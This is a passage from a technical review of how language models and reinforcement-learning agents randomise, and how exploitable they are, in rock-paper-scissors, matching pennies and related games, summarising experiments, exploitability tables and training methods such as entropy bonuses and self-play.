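| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

Four models stayed exploitable, letting an opponent gain about 4 to 14%. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when k was 2, but rarely used it once a large prize made Top look attractive. Nemotron used it nearly every time and still did worst, because it often chose the wrong mix of moves. At k = 8 it played Left as Column in 30.6% of replies instead of the equilibrium 12.5%. Playing Left too often helps Row a lot, because Row earns 8 for matching on Left and would average less than 2 in equilibrium. Always playing Right would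 be just as predictable but would raise Row's earnings by only 7%.

For Haiku and Luna, the gains with the tool were too small to distinguish from zero. This is limited evidence of safety because Foster collected only ten replies per prompt from these models. Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen3.8's, which is based on four times as many replies and is clearly above zero. Foster's upper bounds for an opponent who knew each prompt's exact probabilities are 14.3% for Haiku and 18.5% for Luna.

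A model can also get randomness from its own text. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random-looking string first and then use it to pick an answer. The models often added up the characters' numerical codes, divided by the number of options and used the remainder to choose. For example, the characters in k7Q have codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. With three moves, dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, which could stand for Rock.

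This works because each character adds a little uncertainty, and the sum spreads it over all the moves. Suppose each character, independently of the others, leaves one particular remainder 63% of the time instead of 33%. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound that implies the sum of ten such characters gives each move a probability within half a percentage point of one third, so an opponent could win less than 0.01 points a round. Characters in a model's strings are not really independent, but a second theorem allows for some dependence if the model replaces the sum with a suitable randomly chosen formula.

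The method came close to a real random number generator for some models. When Misaki and Akiba asked the model QwQ-32B for equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, 44% of the probability was in the wrong place with an ordinary prompt and 5% with the string. A real generator scored 7% over the same number of draws, by chance. The method needs a model that can do the arithmetic, and very long strings made the results worse, probably because of calculation errors. It also fails if the model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character of the string. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7, so when it chose between heads and tails this way, it nearly always got tails.

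A complex string is not necessarily random. Misaki and Akiba also had a model write strings one after another at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. The strings' Lempel–Ziv complexity rose as the model reasoned for longer, even though the sampler added no randomness. In principle, anyone with the same model and prompts could reproduce every string.

Misaki and Akiba then tried the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that look for patterns, with 100 rounds per match. When the model used the string, its average score was close to zero. It scored lower with a prompt that told it to use equilibrium strategies but didn't mention a string, and it lost consistently with a prompt that only told it to play well. An average over ten matches is a fairly rough measure, since even a perfectly random player would often average two or three points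 above or below zero.

Each round was a fresh query, so the model couldn't see earlier moves and couldn't alternate, balance its move counts or react to its opponent. The programs could see all the earlier moves, but they could exploit only an uneven mix of moves, and the string removed most of that unevenness. The result doesn't show whether a model would keep using the string faithfully when it can see the score and its opponent's play seems to follow a pattern.

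## How do language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors?

In a repeated game, a language model usually has all the earlier rounds in its prompt. It can use them to predict the opponent, but its own moves may then depend on the history in a way that the opponent can learn. Predicting others and being hard to predict are separate skills. A random player is impossible to predict but makes no predictions. The older language-model agent in Lanctot and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, predicted the opponent's next move and always played the counter, so anyone with a copy of the model could have worked out its moves in advance.

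Most published experiments score models against programs with fixed habits, which mainly tests how well the models predict. Only a few test how predictable the models are to an opponent.

### The habits of six models

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) came closest to copying a human experiment. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 1. Each model played three 50-round matches against every model, including itself. They prompted the models to give a reason before each choice.

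The models played with the payoffs from Zhang and colleagues' human experiment, in which Rock earns extra for beating Scissors and the equilibrium is to play Paper half the time. The models had to learn the exact payoffs from the results.

The models made the same mistake as the people, using the three moves about equally often. Individual people more often had a favourite move, while the models' move frequencies clustered more tightly.

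The models' moves depended on the previous result at least as often as people's did. Zheng and colleagues found a significant link in 63 of the models' 126 records, compared with 36 of 90 for people. (The 126 records come from 63 matches, with two records per match. The paper's total of 45 matches leaves out the 18 in which a model played itself.) The models' records were half as long as the people's, which makes a habit harder to detect, so the real difference may be larger.

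The models' habits were more alike than people's. After a loss, many models moved down more than 60% of the time, and GPT-4o and o1 did so more than 70% of the time. For example, a model that lost with Rock to Paper usually played Scissors next, which would have beaten Paper. The two Claude models also tended to move down after a win.

An opponent could exploit this. Suppose a model moves down after 70% of its losses and otherwise picks evenly between the other two moves. An opponent who has just won with Paper can play Rock, which then wins 70% of the time and loses 15%, for an average gain of 0.55 points under ordinary scoring. The model usually loses again, so the opponent can repeat the strategy.

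### Predicting an opponent

Zheng and colleagues also had each model play three 50-round matches against each of two programs from the human experiment. The first usually repeats its move after a win and moves up after a loss, and the second usually moves down after a win and repeats its move after a loss. The table shows how many more wins each model had than the program, on average.

| Model | Against the first program | Against the second program |
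|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.3 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| o1 | 5.3 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Average | 4.5 | −6.4 |

Averages over three matches are noisy. A random player would typically finish about three wins ahead or behind, so only GPT-4o's lead and DeepSeek-R1's deficit are well beyond what chance would typically produce. The overall averages are more reliable, and they differ from the human results, in which people beat both programs and beat the second by more.

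The models' habit of moving down after a loss could explain much of this. Suppose a program has just won with Paper against the model's Rock. The first program has an 80% chance of playing Paper again, so a model that moves down to Scissors gains an average of 0.7 points. The second program has an 80% chance of moving down to Rock, so Scissors loses an average of 0.7 points. A model could therefore beat the first program without working out anything about it. People adapted more. They repeated winning moves over 20 percentage points more often against the second program than against the first, while the models' response to losing hardly changed.

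More recent models did much better in a larger experiment. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the openly available GPT OSS 120B at a temperature of 0.5. Each model played 20 matches of 300 rounds against each of 15 programs. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the equilibrium is still to choose randomly among the three moves with equal probability. Every round was a new query containing the full history, and the prompt included an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. The human data came from 411 people who had played the same programs in Brockbank and Vul's research.

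90% of the time, seven of the programs followed a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against these programs and found the winning replies sooner. People won at close to the chance rate against the three most complex programs, while these three models did so only against the hardest program. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the match went on.

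To explain these results, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best. Programs scored higher if they accurately predicted a player's next move in games they had not been fitted to, and if their code was simple. For each kind of player, the researchers chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

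All the chosen programs have two main parts. One learns a value for each move from past rewards, usually with separate values for each combination of the two players' last moves. The other counts the opponent's moves, predicts the next one and favours the move that beats it.

| Player | Values for own moves | Opponent's moves counted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | Overall (3 counts) |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | Overall (3 counts) |
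| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 27 | After the opponent's last move (9 counts) |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | After the opponent's last two moves (27 counts) |

The programs for the language models also update the values of moves the player did not choose, using what those moves would have earned. The human program learns only from the move played.

Wang and colleagues conclude that frontier models can be capable of "deeper strategic behavior than humans". "Deeper" means that the models track longer patterns. It doesn't mean they reason through more layers of "what does my opponent think I will do?", because none of the programs accounts for an opponent who is predicting the player. The tables of counts also understate what the human program can learn, since its 27 values let it learn some of the same patterns by trial and error.

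The higher win rates are solid evidence that the three stronger models exploited these programs better than people did. It is less certain that larger tables explain why. AlphaEvolve produces programs that fit the moves, but a different mechanism could produce similar moves. The human program also describes 411 people at once, which could hide more complex play by some of them, while each of the other programs describes a single model. The models also had a written list of every round, whereas people saw a running tally and had to remember the rest.

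Language models can fail to identify a player's rule even when they have a written list of past rounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, gave seven models records of 100 to 1,000 rounds and asked them to identify the two players' rules. Longer records did not help and often made the answers worse, although an ordinary statistical method identified every player's rule at every length. In a further test, four models had to give the next move of players whose moves depended only on the opponent's last move. DeepSeek's reasoning model was right 93% of the time and GPT-5 83%, but GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model were right only 54% and 53% of the time.

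*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested layered reasoning directly by having players face programs at three levels. The level-0 program tends to repeat the moves it has played most. The level-1 program predicts that the player will do the same, and plays the counter. The level-2 program predicts that the player will behave like level 1, and counters that. A player does best by reasoning exactly one level above the program.

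Each match lasted 40 rounds. The researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z, because models have preferences among the usual names, and showed the models only the last ten rounds. GPT-5 and a DeepSeek chat model each played 566 matches, and 172 people played all three programs. GPT-5 scored highest at every level, and its average score rose by about 0.06 points with each level. People's scores fell by 0.03 a level and DeepSeek's by 0.23. When the prompt made DeepSeek predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, its score fell by only 0.12 a level, but its overall score did not improve significantly.

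A random player would average zero at all three levels, so GPT-5's rising scores must come from predicting the programs. DeepSeek's falling scores are harder to interpret because they depend both on how well it predicted the programs and on how hard it was to predict. The level-1 and level-2 programs chose their moves by predicting the player's, and DeepSeek's temperature setting of zero may have made its moves easy to predict.

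Sohail and colleagues also inferred the players' level of reasoning from their moves. GPT-5 most often reasoned one level above the program, at all three of the program's levels. People clearly did so only against the level 0 program. This analysis left out the 45% of rounds in which no level stood out, and players who reasoned at the right level more often did not score significantly higher. The comparison also slightly favours GPT-5, because people had three seconds to choose and no list of recent rounds.

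### Being hard to predict

The most direct way to measure exploitability is to give the opponent access to the model's probabilities. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, in 500 games of 10 rounds each. Before every round, their program read the model's probability for each move, given the history so far, and played the move that beats the most likely one.

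All ten versions lost between 0.15 and 0.50 points a round. The worst, a 70-billion-parameter version, won 17% of rounds and lost 67%. A perfectly informed opponent could have won more, because the one used here did not check whether a different reply would earn more on average and did not plan ahead. People lost 0.05 to 0.17 points a round to the learning programs described earlier, but those programs had to infer the players' habits from their moves, so the figures do not show that people are harder to exploit.

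The other eight programs in the experiment by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues were Brockbank and Vul's predictors. Against the two hardest, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of their rounds, while the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won slightly more than a third. The Gemini and GPT-5.1 result is encouraging, but a win rate doesn't show how many of the other rounds were ties and how many were losses. A player with obvious habits can also do well by outguessing the predictors, as some people did.

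The AlphaEvolve programs suggest that these models are not very random. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chosen program assigned a typical probability of 0.49 to the move the model played, compared with 0.33 for a random player. By a rough calculation, an opponent that predicted moves equally well could have won 0.2 points a round or more while the model kept playing that way. Much of this predictability was probably sensible, because a player who has worked out a fixed program's rule should play the best reply nearly every time. Such predictability would become a weakness only if the opponent changed its rule.

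Ordinary matching pennies is a simpler test, since both players should choose Heads half the time. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four openly available models play 50-round matches against copies of themselves. The prompt included the 50/50 equilibrium, and the temperature was 0.7. They measured how far the two players' overall frequencies were from 50/50, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 in this game.

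When the models answered without reasoning, only the smallest, Llama-3-8B, drifted towards one side. Its average distance was 0.43, the distance two players would get if each chose a favourite side about 72% of the time. The three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, had distances of 0.06 or less, but largely because they alternated between Heads and Tails. Foster found the same alternation in most of the newer models that could see their earlier choices.

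At a temperature of zero, the alternation became perfectly regular. When Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each played against itself, both players switched sides in step, and the player rewarded for matching won all 50 rounds. The losing player had the correct payoffs and the full history in its prompt but never changed its pattern. The distance from equilibrium was exactly zero in both matches.

A model may also be predictable because it doesn't try to randomise. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. In the study's game, each player has seven horses of different speeds. In every round, both players send out an unused horse, and the faster one wins. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each choice, the software privately offered the model a randomly selected horse, so the model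 could randomise just by accepting it.

Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent, including themselves. Yang estimated from each choice whether the model was using the random suggestions. In the first round, accepting the suggested horse multiplies the odds that the model is using the suggestions, rather than following its own plan, by 4.6, and declining multiplies them by 0.4. The weaker models mostly ignored the suggestions, and one kept sending out its fastest horses early whatever the prompt. The stronger models used the suggestions much more when told that random choice was the equilibrium, but tended to stop using them against weak opponents, whose habits they could exploit. A model might accept a suggestion just because the software offers it, so the test measures willingness to randomise only approximately.

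In their simplest rock-paper-scissors prompt, Misaki and Akiba gave the model a general warning that opponents would exploit predictable patterns and told it to vary its moves, but the model still lost consistently.

### What would Lempel–Ziv complexity detect?

No published study appears to have computed Lempel–Ziv complexity on language models' moves in a game. The closest work is Richardeau and colleagues' tests on sequences that models generated without an opponent.

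The habits Zheng and colleagues report are specific enough to show what results the measure would probably give. The table shows three simplified players. Each follows its habit 70% of the time, divides the rest evenly between the other two moves, and chooses at random after any result the habit doesn't cover. The entropies, in bits, are for matches against a random opponent. The last column gives the loss per round, under ordinary scoring, to an opponent who knows the habit and plans ahead.

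| Habit | Entropy given own past moves | Entropy given own past moves and results | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves down after losses | 1.54 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| Moves down after losses and wins | 1.40 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| Moves down after losses, stays after wins, moves up after ties | 1.585 | 1.18 | 0.55 |

Lempel–Ziv complexity can reflect only what the first column of figures measures. If complexity fell in proportion to entropy, the first player would score about 3% below random and the second about 11% below. A 50-round match has 15 to 20 phrases, so the difference would be less than one phrase for the first player and about two for the second. A researcher would need longer matches or many matches to detect the first player's habit.

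The third player, which usually plays the move that beats its opponent's last one, is the most exploitable. LZ76 would miss this pattern completely against a random opponent, because the player's moves would look random too. If two copies played each other and always followed the rule, they would soon repeat the same three or six rounds for the rest of the match, and LZ76 would find only about five phrases in 300 moves.

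Lempel–Ziv complexity would also easily detect the alternation in matching pennies, which doesn't show up in move frequencies. LZ76 divides 50 strictly alternating moves into 3 phrases, compared with about ten for 50 random choices of Heads or Tails.

Existing games are enough for a direct comparison with people. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues recorded 300 matches for each of their four models. Each match has 300 rounds, as do the human sequences in which Kim and colleagues counted phrases. The matches against the eight predictors would be the most informative, because a low phrase count against the fixed programs could be a sign of good play, as it was in Wong and colleagues' Control group.

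## How does training affect predictability?

Most language models know rock-paper-scissors only from text, but a reinforcement-learning agent can play millions of matches before testing. After that much practice, the agent can be almost impossible to exploit, or it can lose every round to an informed opponent. The result depends largely on whom it practises against and whether its training rewards randomness.

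### What maximising reward produces

A reinforcement-learning agent normally learns to maximise its return, the total reward over a match. Against a fixed opponent, it can do this with a deterministic policy, which always chooses the same move in the same situation. Mixing in moves that earn less lowers the return, and mixing moves that earn the same doesn't raise it. For example, against a player who chooses Rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, an agent that learns to play Paper every round has done what its training rewarded, but it will lose every round once its opponent switches to Scissors.

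Training against a random opponent doesn't teach an agent to be unpredictable. Every policy earns zero on average against such an opponent, so the reward doesn't favour an even mix over constant Rock. Mixing helps only if the opponent can react. Fan and Farina (2026) point out in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that randomness in single-agent tasks mainly helps the agent explore and fades as training goes on, whereas an equilibrium policy generally has to stay random.

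Some algorithms can't represent a mixed strategy. Q-learning, for example, estimates how much each move will earn in each situation and plays the one with the highest estimate, apart from occasional exploratory moves. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the moves directly, so they can represent an even mix, but they don't necessarily settle on it.

### Going round in circles

Self-play, in which an agent trains against a copy of itself, is the usual way to provide an opponent that reacts. If the current policy favours Rock, training makes Paper more likely. Once Paper is common, Scissors scores higher, and once Scissors is common, Rock does again.

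Fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the tally of the other's past moves, is a particularly clear example. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the exact sequence when players choose between equally good moves by preferring Rock to Paper and Paper to Scissors. Both players choose Rock once, Paper three times, Scissors five times, Rock seven times and so on, so every round is a tie.

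After 900 rounds, each player has chosen Rock 280 times, Paper 300 times and Scissors 320 times. A player who used the average strategy, drawing moves at random with those frequencies, would lose only 0.022 points a round to an informed opponent. But the next 61 moves are all Rock. If training stops here and the developer keeps the current strategy, the trained player will always play Rock and can lose a full point every round. At the end of each run of Scissors, the average strategy's exploitability falls as 2/(3√t), where t is the number of rounds so far, while the current strategy's exploitability stays at 1. LZ76 would easily detect the pattern, since it divides the 900 moves into 31 phrases, compared with around 150 for random play.

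Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities more gradually, but the probabilities can still circle the equilibrium without reaching it. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) and *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) both show this in rock-paper-scissors. In a repeated version of the game, *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) found that an agent cycled through Rock, Paper and Scissors policies when it trained only against its latest version, but not when it trained against its whole history of past versions.

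The average of the strategies used during training often behaves much better. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes the classical result that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game use no-regret learning, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. A no-regret learner does about as well in the long run as the best single strategy chosen with hindsight. But Savcı (2026) notes in *GARIP* that developers of deep reinforcement-learning agents usually keep the last network. To play the average, they would have to store many earlier versions and pick among them at random. If the agent learned from single rounds, they would also need to pick again every round, because an opponent could otherwise identify one version's habit early in a long match.

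### Rewarding randomness

Another remedy is to add a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. Let q(x) be the average reward for move x, π(x) the agent's probability of playing it, and ρ(x) its probability under the reference policy. Training then maximises

Σₓ π(x) q(x) − α Σₓ π(x) ln(π(x)/ρ(x))

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two policies are the same, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For fixed rewards, the best policy is

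π(x) = ρ(x) exp(q(x)/α) / Σ_y ρ(y) exp(q(y)/α)

If the reference policy chooses each move with equal probability, the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. The solution is then the temperature formula with α in place of T, but it now shapes the policy during training. The table shows the results for an agent training against the Rock-heavy opponent.

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain against this opponent | Exploitability |
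|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 73% | 6% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 33% | 42% | 25% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Against a fixed opponent, even a fairly strong entropy bonus leaves the agent exploitable. The bonus works much better in self-play, because as the two policies approach an even mix, each move's advantage over the others shrinks and the bonus has more influence. If the training steps are small enough, the circling move probabilities spiral in toward the even mix.

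In rock-paper-scissors, an even reference policy is also the equilibrium, so the penalty doesn't distort the result, but in other games it can. In the hiding game in which the hider should choose Left 12.5% of the time, an α of 0.2 for both players would lead the hider to choose Left only about 9% of the time, because the penalty makes the seeker guess Left too often and the hider learns to avoid Left.

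A moving reference avoids this distortion because its pull disappears once the policy stops changing. R-NaD (Regularized Nash Dynamics), an algorithm that helped produce a strong agent for the board game Stratego, periodically resets the reference to the current policy. Savcı instead uses a running average of past policies, which shrinks the circles a little with every update near equilibrium. But a reference that lags too far behind can pull the agent back to an outdated, exploitable policy. This happened in 10 of Savcı's 40 runs with a reset every 200 updates, and in none of the 40 runs with a running average that had the same average lag. This is probably because the lag grows from zero to 200 updates between resets, reaching twice its average. More frequent resets removed the difference.

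*EMAgnet* (2026) also uses a running average and compares it with an even reference. It achieved the lowest exploitability in every test game except a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, where the differences were not statistically significant. In such a small game, the choice of reference may not matter much.

### The benchmark of 43 programs

Lanctot and colleagues built the benchmark first used to test many of these methods on repeated rock-paper-scissors. Its population consists of 25 entries from programming competitions in the early 2000s and 18 simpler programs. Every match lasts 1,000 rounds. "Population return" is an agent's average score per match against a randomly chosen program, and "within-population exploitability" is the average score of the program that does best against that agent. The aggregate score is population return minus within-population exploitability.

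The two strongest programs do well on both measures. Greenberg, which won the second competition, has a population return of 288 and a within-population exploitability of 3.6. Iocaine Powder, which won the first, scores 255 and 5. Iocaine Powder predicts the opponent's move in several ways, such as from move frequencies or similar stretches of history. It turns each prediction into six strategies, some of which allow for an opponent that is also predicting its moves. It then plays the strategy that would have done best so far.

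Lanctot and colleagues trained the basic learning agents in pairs of the same type, playing against each other for 700,000 to a million matches, then tested them against the population. DQN replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network. Boltzmann DQN uses the temperature formula to turn those estimates into probabilities, and A2C is a policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus.

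| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal random play | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Q-learning, sees 1 round | −531.3 | 994.5 |
| Q-learning, sees 3 rounds | −280.7 | 910.6 |
| Q-learning, sees 5 rounds | −89.7 | 405.9 |
| Q-learning, sees 10 rounds | −0.5 | 8.6 |
| DQN | −194.5 | 693.1 |
| Boltzmann DQN, temperature 0.1 | −124.5 | 515.6 |
| Boltzmann DQN, temperature 0.5 | −19.6 | 164.3 |
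| Boltzmann DQN, temperature 1 | 18.0 | 51.9 |
| Boltzmann DQN, temperature 2 | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| A2C | 0.2 | 9.8 |

Equal random play has a true exploitability of zero, so its score of 9.3 comes from chance. The score is the highest of 43 noisy averages, which favours whichever program was luckiest. If each average covers 50 matches, as the paper's description suggests, luck alone would produce a maximum of about 8. The scores for A2C, Q-learning with ten rounds of memory and Boltzmann DQN at temperature 2 are therefore too close to random play's to rank.

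It would be easy to conclude from the table that more memory makes Q-learning safer, but the agent that sees ten rounds had probably learned very little. It has about 3.5 billion possible histories, and a million matches contain only a billion rounds, so it can't have visited most of them even once. Its population return of −0.5 also suggests that it was playing almost at random. (The paper prints its aggregate score as 8.10 and calls this the best of the basic agents, but the paper's own formula gives −9.1.)

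Raising the temperature had a clearer effect on Boltzmann DQN. An increase from 0.1 to 2 cut its within-population exploitability from 516 to 11 points per match. Going from 1 to 2 lowered its return by about 5 points and its exploitability by about 41.

Within-population exploitability is only a lower bound, because the best of 43 old programs may not be the best possible opponent. Lanctot and colleagues looked for stronger opponents by training eight agents against each program, using two learning algorithms and four memory lengths. The best of the eight won an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the best program in the population.

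Some more sophisticated agents both exploited the programs and resisted exploitation. One used a no-regret method that considered simple rules based on the last round, such as copying the opponent's move. It had a population return of 165 and an exploitability of 16. The most successful, PopRL, trained partly against the population and partly against another copy of itself, and also learned to identify its opponent. It had a population return of 258 and an exploitability of 11, for an aggregate score just below Iocaine Powder's. R-NaD had an exploitability of 20 to 40 but no positive return.

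PopRL's figure of 11 may make it look better than it is, because it was trained and tested against the same 43 programs. In a related experiment, an agent that trained against the whole population won about 220 points per match, while agents tested against ten programs they had not trained against won 120 to 130. PopRL might similarly be less well protected against unfamiliar opponents.

Lanctot and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict each program's next move, using up to a million of its matches. The network predicted the competition entries' moves correctly between 48% and 94% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. No program in the population beat the least predictable entry, MarkovBails, by more than 18 points per match on average. An opponent who could predict MarkovBails as well as the network did would win by about 220 points per match, if the wrong guesses were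 split evenly between the other two moves. But MarkovBails reacts to its opponent, so it might become harder or easier to predict once an opponent started using the predictions.

The benchmark's language-model agent is now mostly of historical interest. It used Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, to predict its opponent's next move, then played the move that would beat it. The agent had a population return of 201 and an exploitability of 46, and only three of the benchmark's 43 programs had a better aggregate score. An opponent with a copy of the agent could have won all 1,000 rounds, but none of the programs had a copy, so the measured exploitability was less than a twentieth of the true value.

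### Before and after post-training

A base model is trained to predict text, which it does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often by training it to imitate good answers and rewarding it for preferred ones. This encourages the model to concentrate on the best answer, which is desirable for most questions but makes it easier to beat in rock-paper-scissors.

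West and Potts could isolate the effect of training because all ten of their Llama 3.1 versions came from base models of two sizes. The table shows each version's average loss per round to the program that read its probabilities.

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Tulu-SFT (imitates example answers) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Tulu-DPO (learns from preferences between answers) | 0.35 | 0.34 |
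| Tulu-Full (adds reinforcement learning) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Llama-Instruct (Meta's own post-training) | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The base models lost least at both sizes, but they were still quite exploitable, typically giving their most likely move a probability of about 50%. In some rounds the post-trained models gave one move a much higher probability, which was close to 100% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Instruct. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

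A simple hiding game gave the same result. A model that chose evenly among the hiding places would have won about 86% of rounds. The larger base model won 75.5% and the larger Llama-Instruct only 31%.

An opponent who sees the model's move probabilities can win more than one who has to infer them from ten rounds of play. But the program did not always choose the most profitable reply, and it estimated each move's probability only from the first token. The losses are therefore best read as losses to a strong but imperfect attack by someone with a copy of the model.

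That kind of access is realistic for Llama 3.1, since anyone can download it. If a model is available only as an online service, an opponent can send it the same history repeatedly and count how often it chooses each move. About 400 queries would be enough to estimate a move's probability to within 5 percentage points, without playing a round against the real player. Covering every possible history would soon take a very large number of queries, but an opponent needs to test only the histories they plan to create.

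All ten models belong to one family from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. The direction of the effect fits what Jang and colleagues found when they asked models to follow stated odds.

### Larger games since 2023

Researchers study the same problem in larger imperfect-information games, in which players move simultaneously or can't see everything their opponents can. For years, many believed that ordinary policy-gradient self-play failed in these games and that agents needed specialised game-theoretic algorithms. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues tested this belief with 7,000 training runs in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025).

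Rudolph and colleagues used five games, including a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Each has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, few enough for a program to calculate the best response exactly. They tried 50 settings for every combination of game and algorithm, then ran the best five again with ten new random starts. The specialised algorithms, including R-NaD, did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), and most did considerably worse.

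The entropy bonus was especially important. Average results were best with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01, and Lanctot and colleagues had tried only 0.001 to 0.01 for A2C. Earlier comparisons may therefore have made policy-gradient methods look worse than they are. The evidence is limited because four of the five games are quite similar and Rudolph and colleagues tested only one version of most of the specialised algorithms.

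Newer methods have improved on these results. Fan and Farina identified the randomness of equilibrium play as a source of noise. PPO estimates a move's value partly from what happens afterwards, so the estimate depends on which later moves the players happen to draw. Fan and Farina average over the possible later moves instead. In three games where exploitability can be calculated exactly, this lowered it by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives.

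Long games are also difficult because an agent may rarely reach the situations where mixing matters. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) starts some training games from positions recorded in skilled play. This lowered exploitability in the paper's tests, but it can also teach the agent wrong beliefs about hidden information. Telling the agent which kind of start it was given greatly reduces that problem.

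Self-play agents now beat the best people at some very large games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports a clear victory over the most decorated human Stratego player. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that beat its two strongest human opponents 189–67 and 32–18 in an online strategy game. The agent used a running average of the trained network's parameters, which consistently played better than the latest version.

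Games of this size are too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly, and an agent that usually wins may still be exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues point out that people, and in some cases other programs, have found ways to consistently beat human-level agents for Go, StarCraft and Dota 2. The agents for the smaller games are not perfectly safe either. Rudolph and colleagues found that agents trained with one of the ordinary policy-gradient methods had exploitabilities of about 0.14 and 0.20 points a game in two of these games, where a win is worth 1 point.

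### Attacking a policy that can't change

An opponent usually has to learn a person's habits during the match, and the person may notice and change them. Arai and colleagues' learning program had only 300 rounds with each player. The opponent also can't return the person to their state before the match and try a different strategy.

An attacker has many more chances against a trained policy. If its developers have stopped training it, the attacker can copy it, test the copies on any history of play and train an opponent to beat them. Savcı tests agents this way, freezing the policy and training a new opponent against it. The agents that Lanctot and colleagues trained to exploit individual programs played millions of matches. At three seconds a round, a person would need about 95 years without a break to play even one million matches of 1,000 rounds.

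This makes it risky to compare published losses. People lost about 0.05 points a round to Arai and colleagues' program, while the 43 programs lost an average of 0.42 to the opponents trained against them. Some of that gap may be because the programs are more exploitable, since several were designed to follow very simple rules. But an opponent that had played millions of practice matches against the same person would presumably also win more than 0.05.

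An opponent with a copy of an agent's policy still can't predict its random draws without reconstructing the random number generator. If the agent chooses each move with probability one third regardless of the previous moves, even unlimited practice against the copy won't help such an opponent. But if the agent is safe only because its habit is too complicated to spot in 300 rounds, it loses that protection as soon as someone obtains a copy.

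## What changes when the players adapt to each other?

A policy follows the same rule in every match once its developers stop training it. But people change their habits when they start losing, and a language model with the whole match in its prompt can do the same. If the opponent is adjusting too, a habit measured in the first hundred rounds may be gone by the second hundred, and most of the tests described so far become harder to interpret.

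### What the tests assume

Estimates of entropy and Lempel–Ziv complexity use a sequence's past as a guide to its future. Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation*, describe the two properties that justify this. A source is stationary if a given string of moves has the same probability throughout the match. It is ergodic if almost every long sequence it produces contains strings of moves in the same frequencies, so one long match is enough to describe it.

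A player can be stationary without being ergodic. Suppose a player picks a move at random before each match and plays only that move. Across matches, each move has a probability of one third in every round, so a researcher who pooled many matches would see even play. But within any one match the entropy is zero, and the opponent can predict every later move from the first.

*Estimating the entropy of binary time series* (2008) also requires, in its analysis of Lempel–Ziv estimators, that every outcome be possible again after some fixed number of steps, whatever came before. A player stuck in a cycle fails this condition.

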